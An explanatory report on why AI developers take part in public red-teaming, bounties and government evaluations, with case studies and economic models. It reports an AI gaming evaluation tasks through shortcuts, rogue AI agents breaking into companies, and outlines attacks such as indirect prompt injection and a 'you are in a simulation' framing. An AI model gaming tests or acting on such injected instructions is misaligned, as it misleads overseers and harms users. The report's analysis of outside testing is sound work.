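# Why AI developers take part in public red-teaming and third-party evaluation

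## Public red-teaming and outside evaluation: what developers agree to

Red-teaming an AI model means trying to make it fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The developer, the organisation that trains and releases the model, normally does some of this with its own staff. Many developers also let outsiders try, at hacker conferences, in online competitions, through cash offers for reports, or under private agreements with evaluators and governments. In a public red-teaming event, people outside the developer attack a model under set rules, either live or online. Third-party evaluation, a broader term, means that an organisation other than the developer measures the model's abilities, risks or safeguards, often without an audience.

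Testers look for flaws, meaning behaviour that departs from the model's stated intent and scope, whether or not an attacker provoked it. Developers state that intent and scope in a model card, which also gives test results and known limits. A tester who finds a flaw can write a flaw report, which contains the claim and the evidence for it.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term red-teaming to Cold War military simulations, in which red marked the enemy team and blue the home team. The term then spread to computer security, where it describes professionals breaking into a network as a real intruder would. People attacking chatbots mostly type ordinary sentences, looking for a jailbreak, a prompt or method that gets the model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. CSET objected that prompting covers only part of the danger, since an intruder could also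 steal the model or poison its training data. The 2023 US executive order on AI used the term eight times but defined it broadly. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) quotes the order's definition of it as a kind of "structured testing effort".

Red-teaming exercises vary widely in structure. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods. Some engagements lasted thirty minutes and others two weeks, and some testers had no stated expertise while others held professional licences. They then ran 22,500 automated attacks, changing only the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they spelled out a definition of harm. A developer that agrees to a test is therefore agreeing to a particular design, and the success rate is hard to interpret without knowing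 that design.

How much a developer has to agree to depends on how it releases the model. Users reach a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude, only through servers that the developer or a partner runs. The developer can add filters, limit use and close the account of anyone who keeps asking for forbidden things, so testers want a safe harbour, which is a promise or rule that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, so nobody needs the developer's permission to attack it. Downstream developers build on, alter or deploy a model that another organisation trained, and their versions may behave differently from the one the testers saw.

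### The forms of outside testing

A live event puts testers in one room for a few days, while an online competition runs for weeks and pays prizes. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, hosts many of these competitions on a website called the Arena. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counted 19 public challenges and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. A bounty is a developer's payment to an outsider for an accepted report, and a standing bounty programme has no closing date. OpenAI raised the rewards in its programme in November 2026 (Hale, 2026, *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*).

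Developers arrange invited evaluations, often before release. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan's public Arena offers only models with their safeguards on. The company also runs private arenas for developers, sometimes with the safeguards off, where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements. Microsoft has a looser arrangement, the External Red Team Alliance, through which it works with universities, researchers and regional experts, according to Siva Kumar (2026) in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*.

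Government bodies also test models, under agreements with developers or in programmes that developers can apply to join. Some of these tests measure what a model can do rather than whether its safeguards hold. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that the UK's AI Security Institute had built so far.

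| Form | What the developer supplies | Who sees the results | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live event | Access that tolerates abusive prompts, staff to help write challenges, sometimes equipment and prizes | Organisers and developers first, researchers later | Totals and general findings; sometimes a dataset without developers' names |
| Online competition | Access, prize money, help with designing scenarios | The organiser, sponsoring developers, government institutes | Success rates by model, sometimes with names missing; a small share of the attacks |
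| Standing bounty | Rules on what counts, staff to judge reports, the money | The developer | Usually what the developer allows, often only after a repair |
| Invited evaluation | Early or special access, sometimes with safeguards off; a contract | The developer and the evaluator | Whatever the contract permits, which may be nothing |
| Government testing | Access to the model or to an application that uses it | The agency and the developer | Anything from results for a named model to anonymous scores |

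### DEF CON 2023

In 2021 Twitter ran a small forerunner to the first large public event. It was a bias bounty, which pays outsiders for showing that a model treats groups of people unfairly. *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team* recounts that Rumman Chowdhury led the Twitter team that conducted it. The host was AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists at the DEF CON hacking conference. In *Strength in Numbers*, Rohrer quotes AI Village's founder, Sven Cattell, calling the bounty the first time a company had allowed public access to its model for scrutiny. That may be true of formal invitations, but people could already download open-weight models and probe them as they liked.

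Cattell, Chowdhury and Austin Carson, founder of the nonprofit SeedAI, went on to organise the Generative Red Team challenge at DEF CON in Las Vegas in August 2023. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, they first planned to use image generators but switched to text, partly because images disturb people more, and gave up in January 2023 for lack of willing developers. A trial with college students in March and support from the White House science office revived the plan. Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI had signed on by the public announcement on 4 May, and Cohere and Meta followed, bringing the total to eight. Microsoft also took part, and CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* counts it as a ninth developer.

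The negotiations produced two conditions: the organisers would conceal which model belonged to which developer, and disclosure would wait until six months after the conference, following a process like the one for publishing software vulnerabilities. The organisers needed access keys that the developers would not cancel when thousands of people asked the models for hate speech. Scale AI already stored similar keys for most of these developers, so it built the testing platform. Google provided and configured the laptops. Chowdhury's organisation, Humane Intelligence, led the design of the challenges "in equal partnership" with the developers, the White House and civil society groups, as she put it in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

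Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took turns at 156 Chromebooks. Each had 50 minutes to do as many of the 21 challenges as they could, and the top three scorers won NVIDIA graphics cards worth about $4,500 each. The participants exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations.

The challenges followed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement of principles. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slide deck, lists them all. Participants had to, for example, extract a hidden credit card number, get the model to make an arithmetic mistake, or make it assert that some group of people is less valuable than others. In another challenge, the model played a company's systems administrator, and the player had to persuade it to grant administrator rights. Another asked for a harmful task that the model would perform in a foreign language but not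 in English. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, while the least popular, about models overcorrecting on behalf of minorities, drew 191. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations as successes, and the organisers accepted 2,702, or 42 per cent, although the slides give the rate as 45.39 per cent.

Grading was harder than in an ordinary hacking contest, where a player either has the password or doesn't. CyberScoop describes one participant who got a model to state that doctors have more value than other professions. The judges disagreed about whether that was a failure.

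Nobody can tell from these results which developer's model held up best. The dataset does not label outputs by developer, and labels alone would not have made the comparison fair. According to the organisers' transparency report, parts of which appear in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems that combined a model with further safety layers. NVIDIA entered its NeMo model together with NeMo Guardrails, software that keeps a model's answers within limits, while CyberScoop found at least one "naked" model with few or no safeguards. If a prompt broke the naked model but failed against a filtered system, the filter might explain the whole difference. A research model with little safety training was also probably not what that developer's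 customers were using.

The developers received the results before anyone else. Mislove, an official in the White House science office, wrote shortly after the event that the organisers would give the companies the data to improve their models, and would later publish a report and, hopefully, open the data to approved researchers. Staff of Cohere and Google co-wrote the transparency report, published in 2024, and every partner received it for review beforehand, though the report describes its analysis as independent. "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like," Cattell told CyberScoop. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* concedes that the 2023 event, which was run as a game, uncovered no unknown flaws and gave no insight into improving the models. In 2024 the organisers switched to cash bounties for documented flaws in a single open model, OLMo, as *To Err is AI* (2024)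 describes.

### Pilots in the United States and Singapore

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which combined scripted prompts, red-teaming and trials with ordinary users. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Each application had to work within limits that testers tried to break. One discussed television series without giving away the plot, as a harmless stand-in for guarding private or dangerous information. The others planned meals around dietary restrictions and gave travel advice. Anyone over 18 living in the United States could apply to join the red-teaming, and 457 people enrolled, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). The 30 best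 scorers then attacked office software from four companies at a security conference that October, with a US government partner that the organisers do not name.

Developers gave NIST access to their applications through a programming interface and got considerable anonymity in return. NIST (2025) published example scores for "Application A", "B" and "C" without naming the developers, and warned that the scores can't be meaningfully compared because each application had a different task. Participants could learn more than the public. NIST told prospective entrants that its evaluations often let organisations compare themselves with others on the same tests, and typically end with a workshop for participants only.

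Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) named the developers whose models it tested in its November and December 2024 challenge, also run with Humane Intelligence. The models were AI Singapore's SEA-LION, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Cohere's Aya and Meta's Llama 3.1. All but Claude are open-weight, so IMDA could have tested them without asking their developers. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* records 54 experts in linguistics, sociology and cultural studies from nine countries, plus more than 300 online participants. They looked for cultural stereotypes in English and regional languages, and the experts had instructions to write as ordinary users would, not as attackers. In half a day they collected 1,335 biased answers, 86 per cent of them after a single prompt. Regional languages accounted for 69 per cent of the biased answers, a figure IMDA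 treats as indicative only because the testers' command of each language affected it.

### Who joined in 2025 and 2026

Most of the large events since then have been online and targeted agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a challenge with 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models and $171,800 in prizes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the co-sponsors, and co-sponsoring developers received the full set of attacks. Gray Swan (2025) published the attack success rate for every model, from 1.47 per cent against a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49 per cent against a Llama model. It withheld the names of seven models at the developers' request, and none of those seven was among the eight most resistant.

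Later that year, the third Generative Red Team, at DEF CON, offered bounties for showing that the tests behind model cards were incomplete or wrong. OpenAI held its own contest for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, on the data-science site Kaggle. Durner, who won a prize, reports on the contest in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*.

In late 2025 Gray Swan began a recurring competition on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. The first round drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) count 8,648 successes in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* A model could be attacked without its developer taking part. The 13 included models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but the only developers with employees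 among the paper's co-authors are OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Partner developers received the attacks on their own models and on the open-weight ones, and the British and American government institutes received all the attacks. Gray Swan publicly released the testing software and 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen that were chosen because they didn't work on any closed model.

The competition returned in the first quarter of 2026 and again in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection AI. Trend Micro included AI products in its 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest, where contestants attack software and a successful exploit can compromise the underlying computer as well as the model. Singapore held a second challenge, with Google and AI Singapore as supporting developers, in which more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to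 make simulated apps leak data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes an app that withstood 58 techniques in English over more than an hour, then leaked its secret immediately in response to a simple question in Khmer.

Gray Swan's largest competition so far ran until early November 2026 and offered $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The rules required a human to operate each agent under test. Anyone who ignored an agent that had started doing things it shouldn't faced a ban from that contest and later ones.

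## The commercial case: useful findings and a credible claim to quality

Developers put staff time, model access and often prize money into these exercises. The commercial argument for doing so is that outsiders find flaws that employees miss, cost less than employees would, and produce attacks the developer can reuse. Their findings may also convince customers who would discount the developer's own claims about its product. A developer that treats security researchers well may receive more reports from them and hire a few.

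### Testers a developer does not employ

Before DEF CON 2023, developers' staff talked mostly about the variety of people who would test their models. Michael Sellitto, a policy executive at Anthropic, hoped the crowd would find "areas in the risk surface that we maybe haven't touched yet", as CyberScoop's *Hacker vs. machine at DEF CON* reported. Chris Rohlf, a security engineer at Meta, said a large group with different perspectives was "hard to recreate internally" or by paying outside experts. Axios' *Thousands of hackers are throwing the world's cyber arsenal at AI models* (2023) reported more broadly that developers hoped to avoid the mistakes of earlier innovators, who had released technology without preparing it for hostile users.

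Anthropic had already hired 324 people to provoke an AI assistant, but about 50 of them wrote roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, and the company called the approach expensive. At DEF CON the developers got about seven times as many testers and, according to Chowdhury, paid nothing to take part. Capelouto (2023), in *Why AI companies are turning their chatbots over to hackers*, concluded that they were "essentially getting a mass volume of testing and research for free". That leaves out the cost of Google's laptops and of the staff who helped write the challenges, but the testing was still cheap for so many people. The testers were also unlike a developer's security team. They included 220 community college students, according to Business Wire, and more than 60 residents of Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, who came with a group called Black Tech Street.

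Variety is useful only if it produces findings, and testers at DEF CON 2023 found no previously unknown flaws. Better evidence of useful findings comes from smaller groups that a developer chose for their expertise. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes testers who got the image generator DALL-E to produce sexual images by using "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked.

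Large contests can still reach people no developer would have known to invite. In Gray Swan's competition on indirect prompt injection, Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked on several models and scenarios with only small changes of wording. The largest family, written entirely by one participant, told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. It succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Three others among the hundreds of entrants each wrote another of the families alone.

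### What outside bug-hunters cost

That competition had a prize pool of $40,000, or less than $5 for each successful attack, not counting the cost of running the models and the contest. AI developers have published little else about what outside testing costs them. Software companies have run bounties for much longer, and economists and security researchers have studied the results.

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) examined three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google's Chrome programme paid about $580,000 for 501 bounties, and Mozilla's Firefox programme about $570,000 for 190. Outsiders in these programmes found 28 per cent of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24 per cent of those in Firefox's. By the researchers' calculation, quoted by the trade site Network Computing, Chrome's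 rewards averaged $485 a day and Firefox's $658, while one developer on a browser security team cost around $500. They also estimated that bounties were 2 to 100 times as cost-effective as hiring expert researchers, according to Threatpost's *Researchers Find Bug Bounty Programs Pay Economic Rewards*. Even the low end of that range favours bounties, though the range is too wide to use for budgeting.

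Ordinary companies seem to get similar value from bug bounties. Walshe and Simpson collected data on 212 programmes on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for other organisations, for *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*. The average programme cost $83,950 a year and brought in 156 valid reports, 13 of them critical. Hiring one more software engineer would have cost about $65,000 in the first year, based on a London salary of £41,700. A leading AI developer presumably pays a security specialist far more than that, so its comparison should favour bounties even more. Sridhar and Ng (2021) used a large proprietary dataset and also found bounties cost-effective for companies of all types, though Ng worked at HackerOne, which sells the service.

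Bounties are cheap partly because the company pays only for success, so the searchers bear the risk of finding nothing. Most people who earned rewards from Chrome or Firefox had received only one. Researchers may spend weeks on a bug and earn nothing because someone else reported it first, and 30 to 40 per cent of submissions are duplicates, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022). Public recognition can also replace some of the money. In the economic model of *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), each extra dollar's worth of recognition lets a company cut its bounty for a severe bug by 50 cents. Recognition has its own costs, such as careful handling of reports and legal protection for the people who send them. In the same model, a company that removes more of its severe bugs before release should offer less for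 those that remain.

Paying more seems to buy better reports. In July 2024 Google raised its top bounty from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, a 2025 paper by Wang, Banchio and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, compares the months before and after. Bugs that reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, while the total rose only from about 35 to 48. The elasticity, which is the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in average reward, was 1.34 for exceptional bugs, with a wide margin of error, and 0.21 for all bugs. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a few of them were very productive.

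Wang and colleagues leave open whether Google's own engineers would have found the same bugs anyway. This matters for the cost argument because a company that pays for a bug its staff would have caught a week later learns of it only a week sooner. The studies of browsers and HackerOne don't resolve the question either.

Developers also need people to read the reports, few of which may qualify for payment. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) cites figures showing that only 4 to 5 per cent of submissions to the public programmes of Google, Facebook and GitHub did. Trail of Bits sells security consulting, so it has an interest in its conclusion that hiring consultants is more practical. AI has since made the problem worse, because a plausible report now takes almost no effort to write but still takes an engineer's time to check. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped taking reports of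 product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty programme. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google blamed a surge of automated submissions, most of them invalid.

Contests against AI models avoid much of this expense because software can grade the attempts. In the prompt-injection competition, code checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also scored the agent's reply to the user. Participants asked for a verdict on only about a quarter of their attempts. Automated grading works when the organisers have decided beforehand what counts as failure. Bounties for flaws that nobody has thought of yet are the most likely to find something new, but they still need human readers.

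### Attacks that a developer can use again

An AI developer can keep running an attack against later models, whereas a software bug report has little use once the bug is fixed. Ahmad and colleagues explain how OpenAI did this with DALL-E 3, after testers found weaknesses around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' own. It then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the language model that passes users' requests to the image generator refused or sufficiently rewrote the prompts that broke the rules. OpenAI could repeat this check quickly and cheaply on later versions. Ahmad and colleagues admit that human red-teaming is expensive, and they treat this kind of reuse as the way to get full value from it.

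Contest organisers do something similar for the whole field. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a test set built from Gray Swan's spring 2025 challenge. The organisers chose up to five strong attacks for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour, 4,700 in all. They ran these attacks against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. Most agents broke the rules on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 tries. The organisers plan to keep the set as a private leaderboard and refresh it through later contests. Secrecy helps keep the set useful, because a developer learns little from testing a model on attacks used to train it.

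How much a developer gains from such data depends on how robust its model already is. Dziemian and colleagues tested attacks that had worked on one model against the others. The 44 that had worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen worked on Opus. The Qwen attacks that Anthropic received were therefore of little use for hardening Opus. Anthropic's rivals did not receive the 44 Opus attacks, which could have helped them most.

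The data also go out of date quickly. Dziemian and colleagues repeat the contest because new attacks can defeat defences that once blocked every attack in testing. A developer that wants current attacks therefore has to keep taking part and paying.

### Support for claims about the product

OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help to validate its safety claims, protect it against blind spots and build trust. It offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free model use, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result. Ahmad and colleagues add that independent testers reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest".

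The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders can confirm a developer's results, test its claims with different methods, or supply expertise that it lacks. Supplying expertise has the clearest commercial benefit, since it saves a developer from "maintaining large standing teams across every possible risk domain". For example, a developer might need a biosecurity specialist for only three weeks before a release. For its GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent releases, OpenAI brought in experts to try their own biological scenarios and score how much the model would help a novice.

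One way to confirm results is to have outsiders review them, as OpenAI did with its open-weight model gpt-oss. The company retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to learn whether a malicious user could do the same. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. It changed the procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A customer can learn more from that record than from a statement that outsiders were consulted.

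These documents are also advocacy, and they show what developers want readers to believe about their motives. OpenAI writes about trust and the Forum about stakeholder confidence, but neither presents sales as a reason for outside assessment. The Forum adds that outside assessments cannot replace internal ones. It also concedes that a lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare, which makes them less useful to a customer choosing between two products.

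### Researchers and recruits

Developers compete with one another, and with every other bounty programme, for skilled testers. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of 35 programmes on HackerOne, found that each new programme drew submissions away from the existing ones. Money isn't the only attraction. Walshe and Simpson note that almost 10 per cent of reports earned no bounty, and that many hackers work for reputation, which brings invitations to private programmes. OpenAI's testers get early access to unreleased models, which is a good reason to take part, but Ahmad and colleagues list this access as a risk because it can give testers an unfair lead in research or business.

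There is less evidence that recruitment is a motive. The winner at DEF CON 2023 was a computer science student at Stanford, the sort of person a developer might want to hire, but the statements from OpenAI and the Forum do not give hiring as a reason for outside testing. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* accepts hiring the occasional bounty hunter but warns against doing so systematically. Researchers with different backgrounds find different bugs, so a company that keeps hiring its best outsiders may lose that variety.

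### What joining tells buyers

Customers can't easily see how well a model resists attack, and every developer will say that its model is safe. Joining a public test can be a more convincing signal (a "costly signal", in economics) if a developer with a weak model has more to lose from it than one with a sound model.

In an invented example, one developer has a sound model and another has a weak one. Each gains 5 points of buyers' trust by joining a test. If the organisers publish the flaws under the developers' names, the sound developer loses 2 points and the weak one loses 8. If the organisers publish anonymous results, each developer loses only 1 point.

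| Results | Developer | Trust earned | Cost | Net gain | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Sound | 5 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Named | Weak | 5 | 8 | −3 | No |
| Anonymous | Sound | 5 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Anonymous | Weak | 5 | 1 | 4 | Yes |

With named results, only the sound developer joins, so buyers can conclude that a developer who joins has a sound model. This holds for any reward between 2 and 8. Above 8, the weak developer would join too and accept the embarrassment. With anonymous results, the downside of joining is the same for both developers, so no reward can attract only the sound one. Buyers who notice that everyone joins should cut the reward, and if they cut it below 1, neither developer has a reputational reason to take part. Until they notice, even the sound developer gains more from the anonymous test, 4 instead of 3, so it has little reason to demand named results.

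The useful findings described earlier weaken the signal further. Suppose the named test also shows the weak developer how to repair its model, and that this is worth 4. The developer's total becomes 5 + 4 − 8 = 1, so it now joins. If a test is useful enough for engineering, developers of every quality will join, and buyers will have to look at the results because they can no longer judge quality from the decision to join.

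DEF CON 2023 was close to the anonymous case because its results were unlabelled. Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest was closer to the named case, publishing attack success rates from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a model could appear in the ranking without its developer taking part, so readers learn about a model from its score rather than from its developer's decision to join. Dziemian and colleagues caution against treating the scores as measures of security in real use, since attackers spread their effort unevenly and knew more about each scenario than a real intruder would.

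### What silence tells buyers

Buyers might also learn something from developers that publish nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the reasoning in 1981. Suppose developers' test scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and buyers pay according to the score they expect. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 50, so every developer with a score above 50 gains by publishing. Buyers then work out that the remaining developers average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the very worst have nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling, and Stahl and Strausz (2017) attribute it to buyers thinking less of a seller when a signal is missing.

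Real sellers often disclose nothing about their quality anyway, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats the reasons as one of the main theoretical questions in its field. In 1998 the US restaurant trade association fought a rule requiring Los Angeles County restaurants to display their hygiene grades. It would have had little reason to fight the rule if diners already assumed the worst of any restaurant that displayed no grade.

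The argument holds only if buyers can verify a published result, disclosure places little burden on the developer, and buyers know that a result exists. Small departures from these conditions change the outcome considerably. If publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points would, every developer that scored below 20 stays silent. If only half the developers have been tested and buyers can't tell which half, those that scored below about 41 can hide among the untested.

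AI test scores are hard to verify because they depend heavily on how the evaluator ran the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) includes an example from METR, an independent evaluator that measures the length of task a model can complete, in hours of human work. METR first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of the tasks, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, giving models ten times as much text to work with raised performance by up to 59 per cent. OpenAI recommends that evaluators publish their set-up, budget and checks along with the score. That would help specialists, but most buyers could not repeat the test, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that replication takes substantial time and computing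 power.

Disclosure can also carry risks. A developer can safely publish an overall success rate, but others need the attacks themselves to check it, and those attacks also show people how to misuse the model. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a jailbreak that is not yet widely known can speed up its abuse. A bad result published under the developer's name may also put off buyers and investors or expose the developer to legal liability.

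The last condition, that buyers know a result exists, fails most clearly in private evaluations before release. OpenAI requires assessors to sign nondisclosure agreements, and the contract excerpts it has published classify both the assessors' work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. One excerpt requires OpenAI's written approval before any publication, while another lets researchers publish noncommercial work on versions already open to the public. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR and others, including some on GPT-5. But a customer who finds no outside report on a new model can't tell whether nobody tested it, the results were bad, or OpenAI withheld its approval.

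## The political case: standing with governments and influence over rules

Governments also take an interest in outside testing, and they can buy a developer's models, restrict them or write rules for the whole industry. According to the political case, developers join outside testing largely to earn officials' trust, which they hope will help them avoid regulation or influence what it requires.

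### DEF CON and the commitments of July 2023

The White House science office helped revive the DEF CON 2023 event, so developers that joined were showing goodwill to the administration as well as to hackers. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told Politico, in a remark republished by the Washington think tank CNAS, that hacker conferences had been "fairly fringe" and had become "something that governments participate in a really significant way".

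A few weeks before the conference, seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments, published in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised internal and external red-teaming for every major release, covering misuse, risks to society and national security, and agreed to draw on independent experts. They also agreed to offer bounties, contests or prizes for reports of unsafe behaviour, or to add AI to their existing bug bounties. Their public reports on new models would include the results of adversarial testing, but the developers could withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

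Most of these developers already did red-teaming with their own staff. According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, this was the first time they had all promised to let outside experts test their systems before release. But the promise applied only to models more powerful overall than the models then available, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a developer could release a model as strong as GPT-4 without outside testing and still keep its word. The text sets no minimum amount of testing, gives testers no right to publish and includes no penalty for breaking the promise.

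The developers intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. White House officials called the commitments a "bridge to regulation", and their introduction says that new laws and enforcement will be necessary. However, a developer could sign in the hope that voluntary testing would make a law seem less urgent.

### Self-regulation as a way to avoid a stricter rule

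The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) explain the reasoning behind that hope in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a paper about pollution. In their model, a firm first decides how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they campaign, they and the industry compete to influence the legal standard. Otherwise, the voluntary level stands. The firm can therefore prevent a campaign, which economists call pre-emption, by cleaning up just enough that citizens don't think campaigning is worth the money and effort.

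In a simplified version for AI with made-up numbers, a strict testing law is worth 10 to the public and costs the developer 8. A successful campaign for the law costs the public 4.

| | No voluntary testing | Real voluntary testing | Empty promise that the public believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public thinks it already has | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| What a law would seem to add | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Does a campaign costing 4 seem worthwhile? | Yes | No | No |
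| Developer's cost | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Public's actual gain | 10 − 4 = 6 | 7 | 2 |

Real voluntary testing leaves both the developer and the public better off than a law would, because the public saves the cost of campaigning for one. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found conditions under which self-regulation benefits everyone. But the public has to be able to tell real testing from an empty promise. If it is fooled, the developer avoids the law at a cost of 1 and the public loses.

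The developer also has to do more when campaigning becomes easier. If public anger over a series of accidents cuts the cost of a campaign from 4 to 1, voluntary testing has to be worth at least 9 to prevent a campaign. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found evidence of this effect in American data on toxic chemicals. Firms reduced their releases more where membership of conservation groups, which the researchers used to measure the threat of regulation, was higher.

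Applied to AI, the model predicts that developers will offer more testing when a law looks likely. Under this model, they have no reason to ask for a strict law themselves.

### Testing agreements with the US government

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a unit of NIST, then called the AI Safety Institute, test their models. The Trump administration reorganised the unit as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the administration also renegotiated both agreements to fit its own priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

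NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what the model can do. Specialists from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

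The timing of the new CAISI agreements is consistent with developers trying to pre-empt regulation. The day before CAISI announced them, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on vetting models before release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that officials were thinking of making such tests compulsory. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June made them voluntary. Still, the developers had probably been negotiating for some time before the story appeared, and the administration had its own reason to want access, since Anthropic had announced in April that its Claude Mythos Preview could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help.

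In return for access, a developer gets free testing from people who may know about threats that commercial evaluators can't discuss. It also gets regular contact with the government, since the commerce secretary has made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" on testing. Hatheway (2026) objects to that role in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* because she wants an evaluator independent of the industry. The contact is a large part of the benefit for a developer that hopes to influence the rules.

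The public gets much less information. The administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or any controls that might follow from a bad result. NIST has published a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with other models on nine public benchmarks and one internal test. Outsiders cannot tell from the figure of 40 evaluations how many found a serious problem, or whether a developer delayed a release because of one.

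### The framework of August 2026

The June order also set a deadline for a testing framework, and the White House said on 3 August that the framework was finished. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) describes tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks and notes that rogue AI agents had broken into real companies weeks earlier.

The next day, officials explained the framework to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. Masnick (2026), in *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad*, quotes Wired's account of the terms. A developer may submit a new model up to 30 days before public release. The government measures the model's cyber abilities against classified benchmarks, then shares the model with federal agencies and trusted corporate partners. Wired describes 30 days as the maximum, so a developer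 could apparently submit a model much closer to release.

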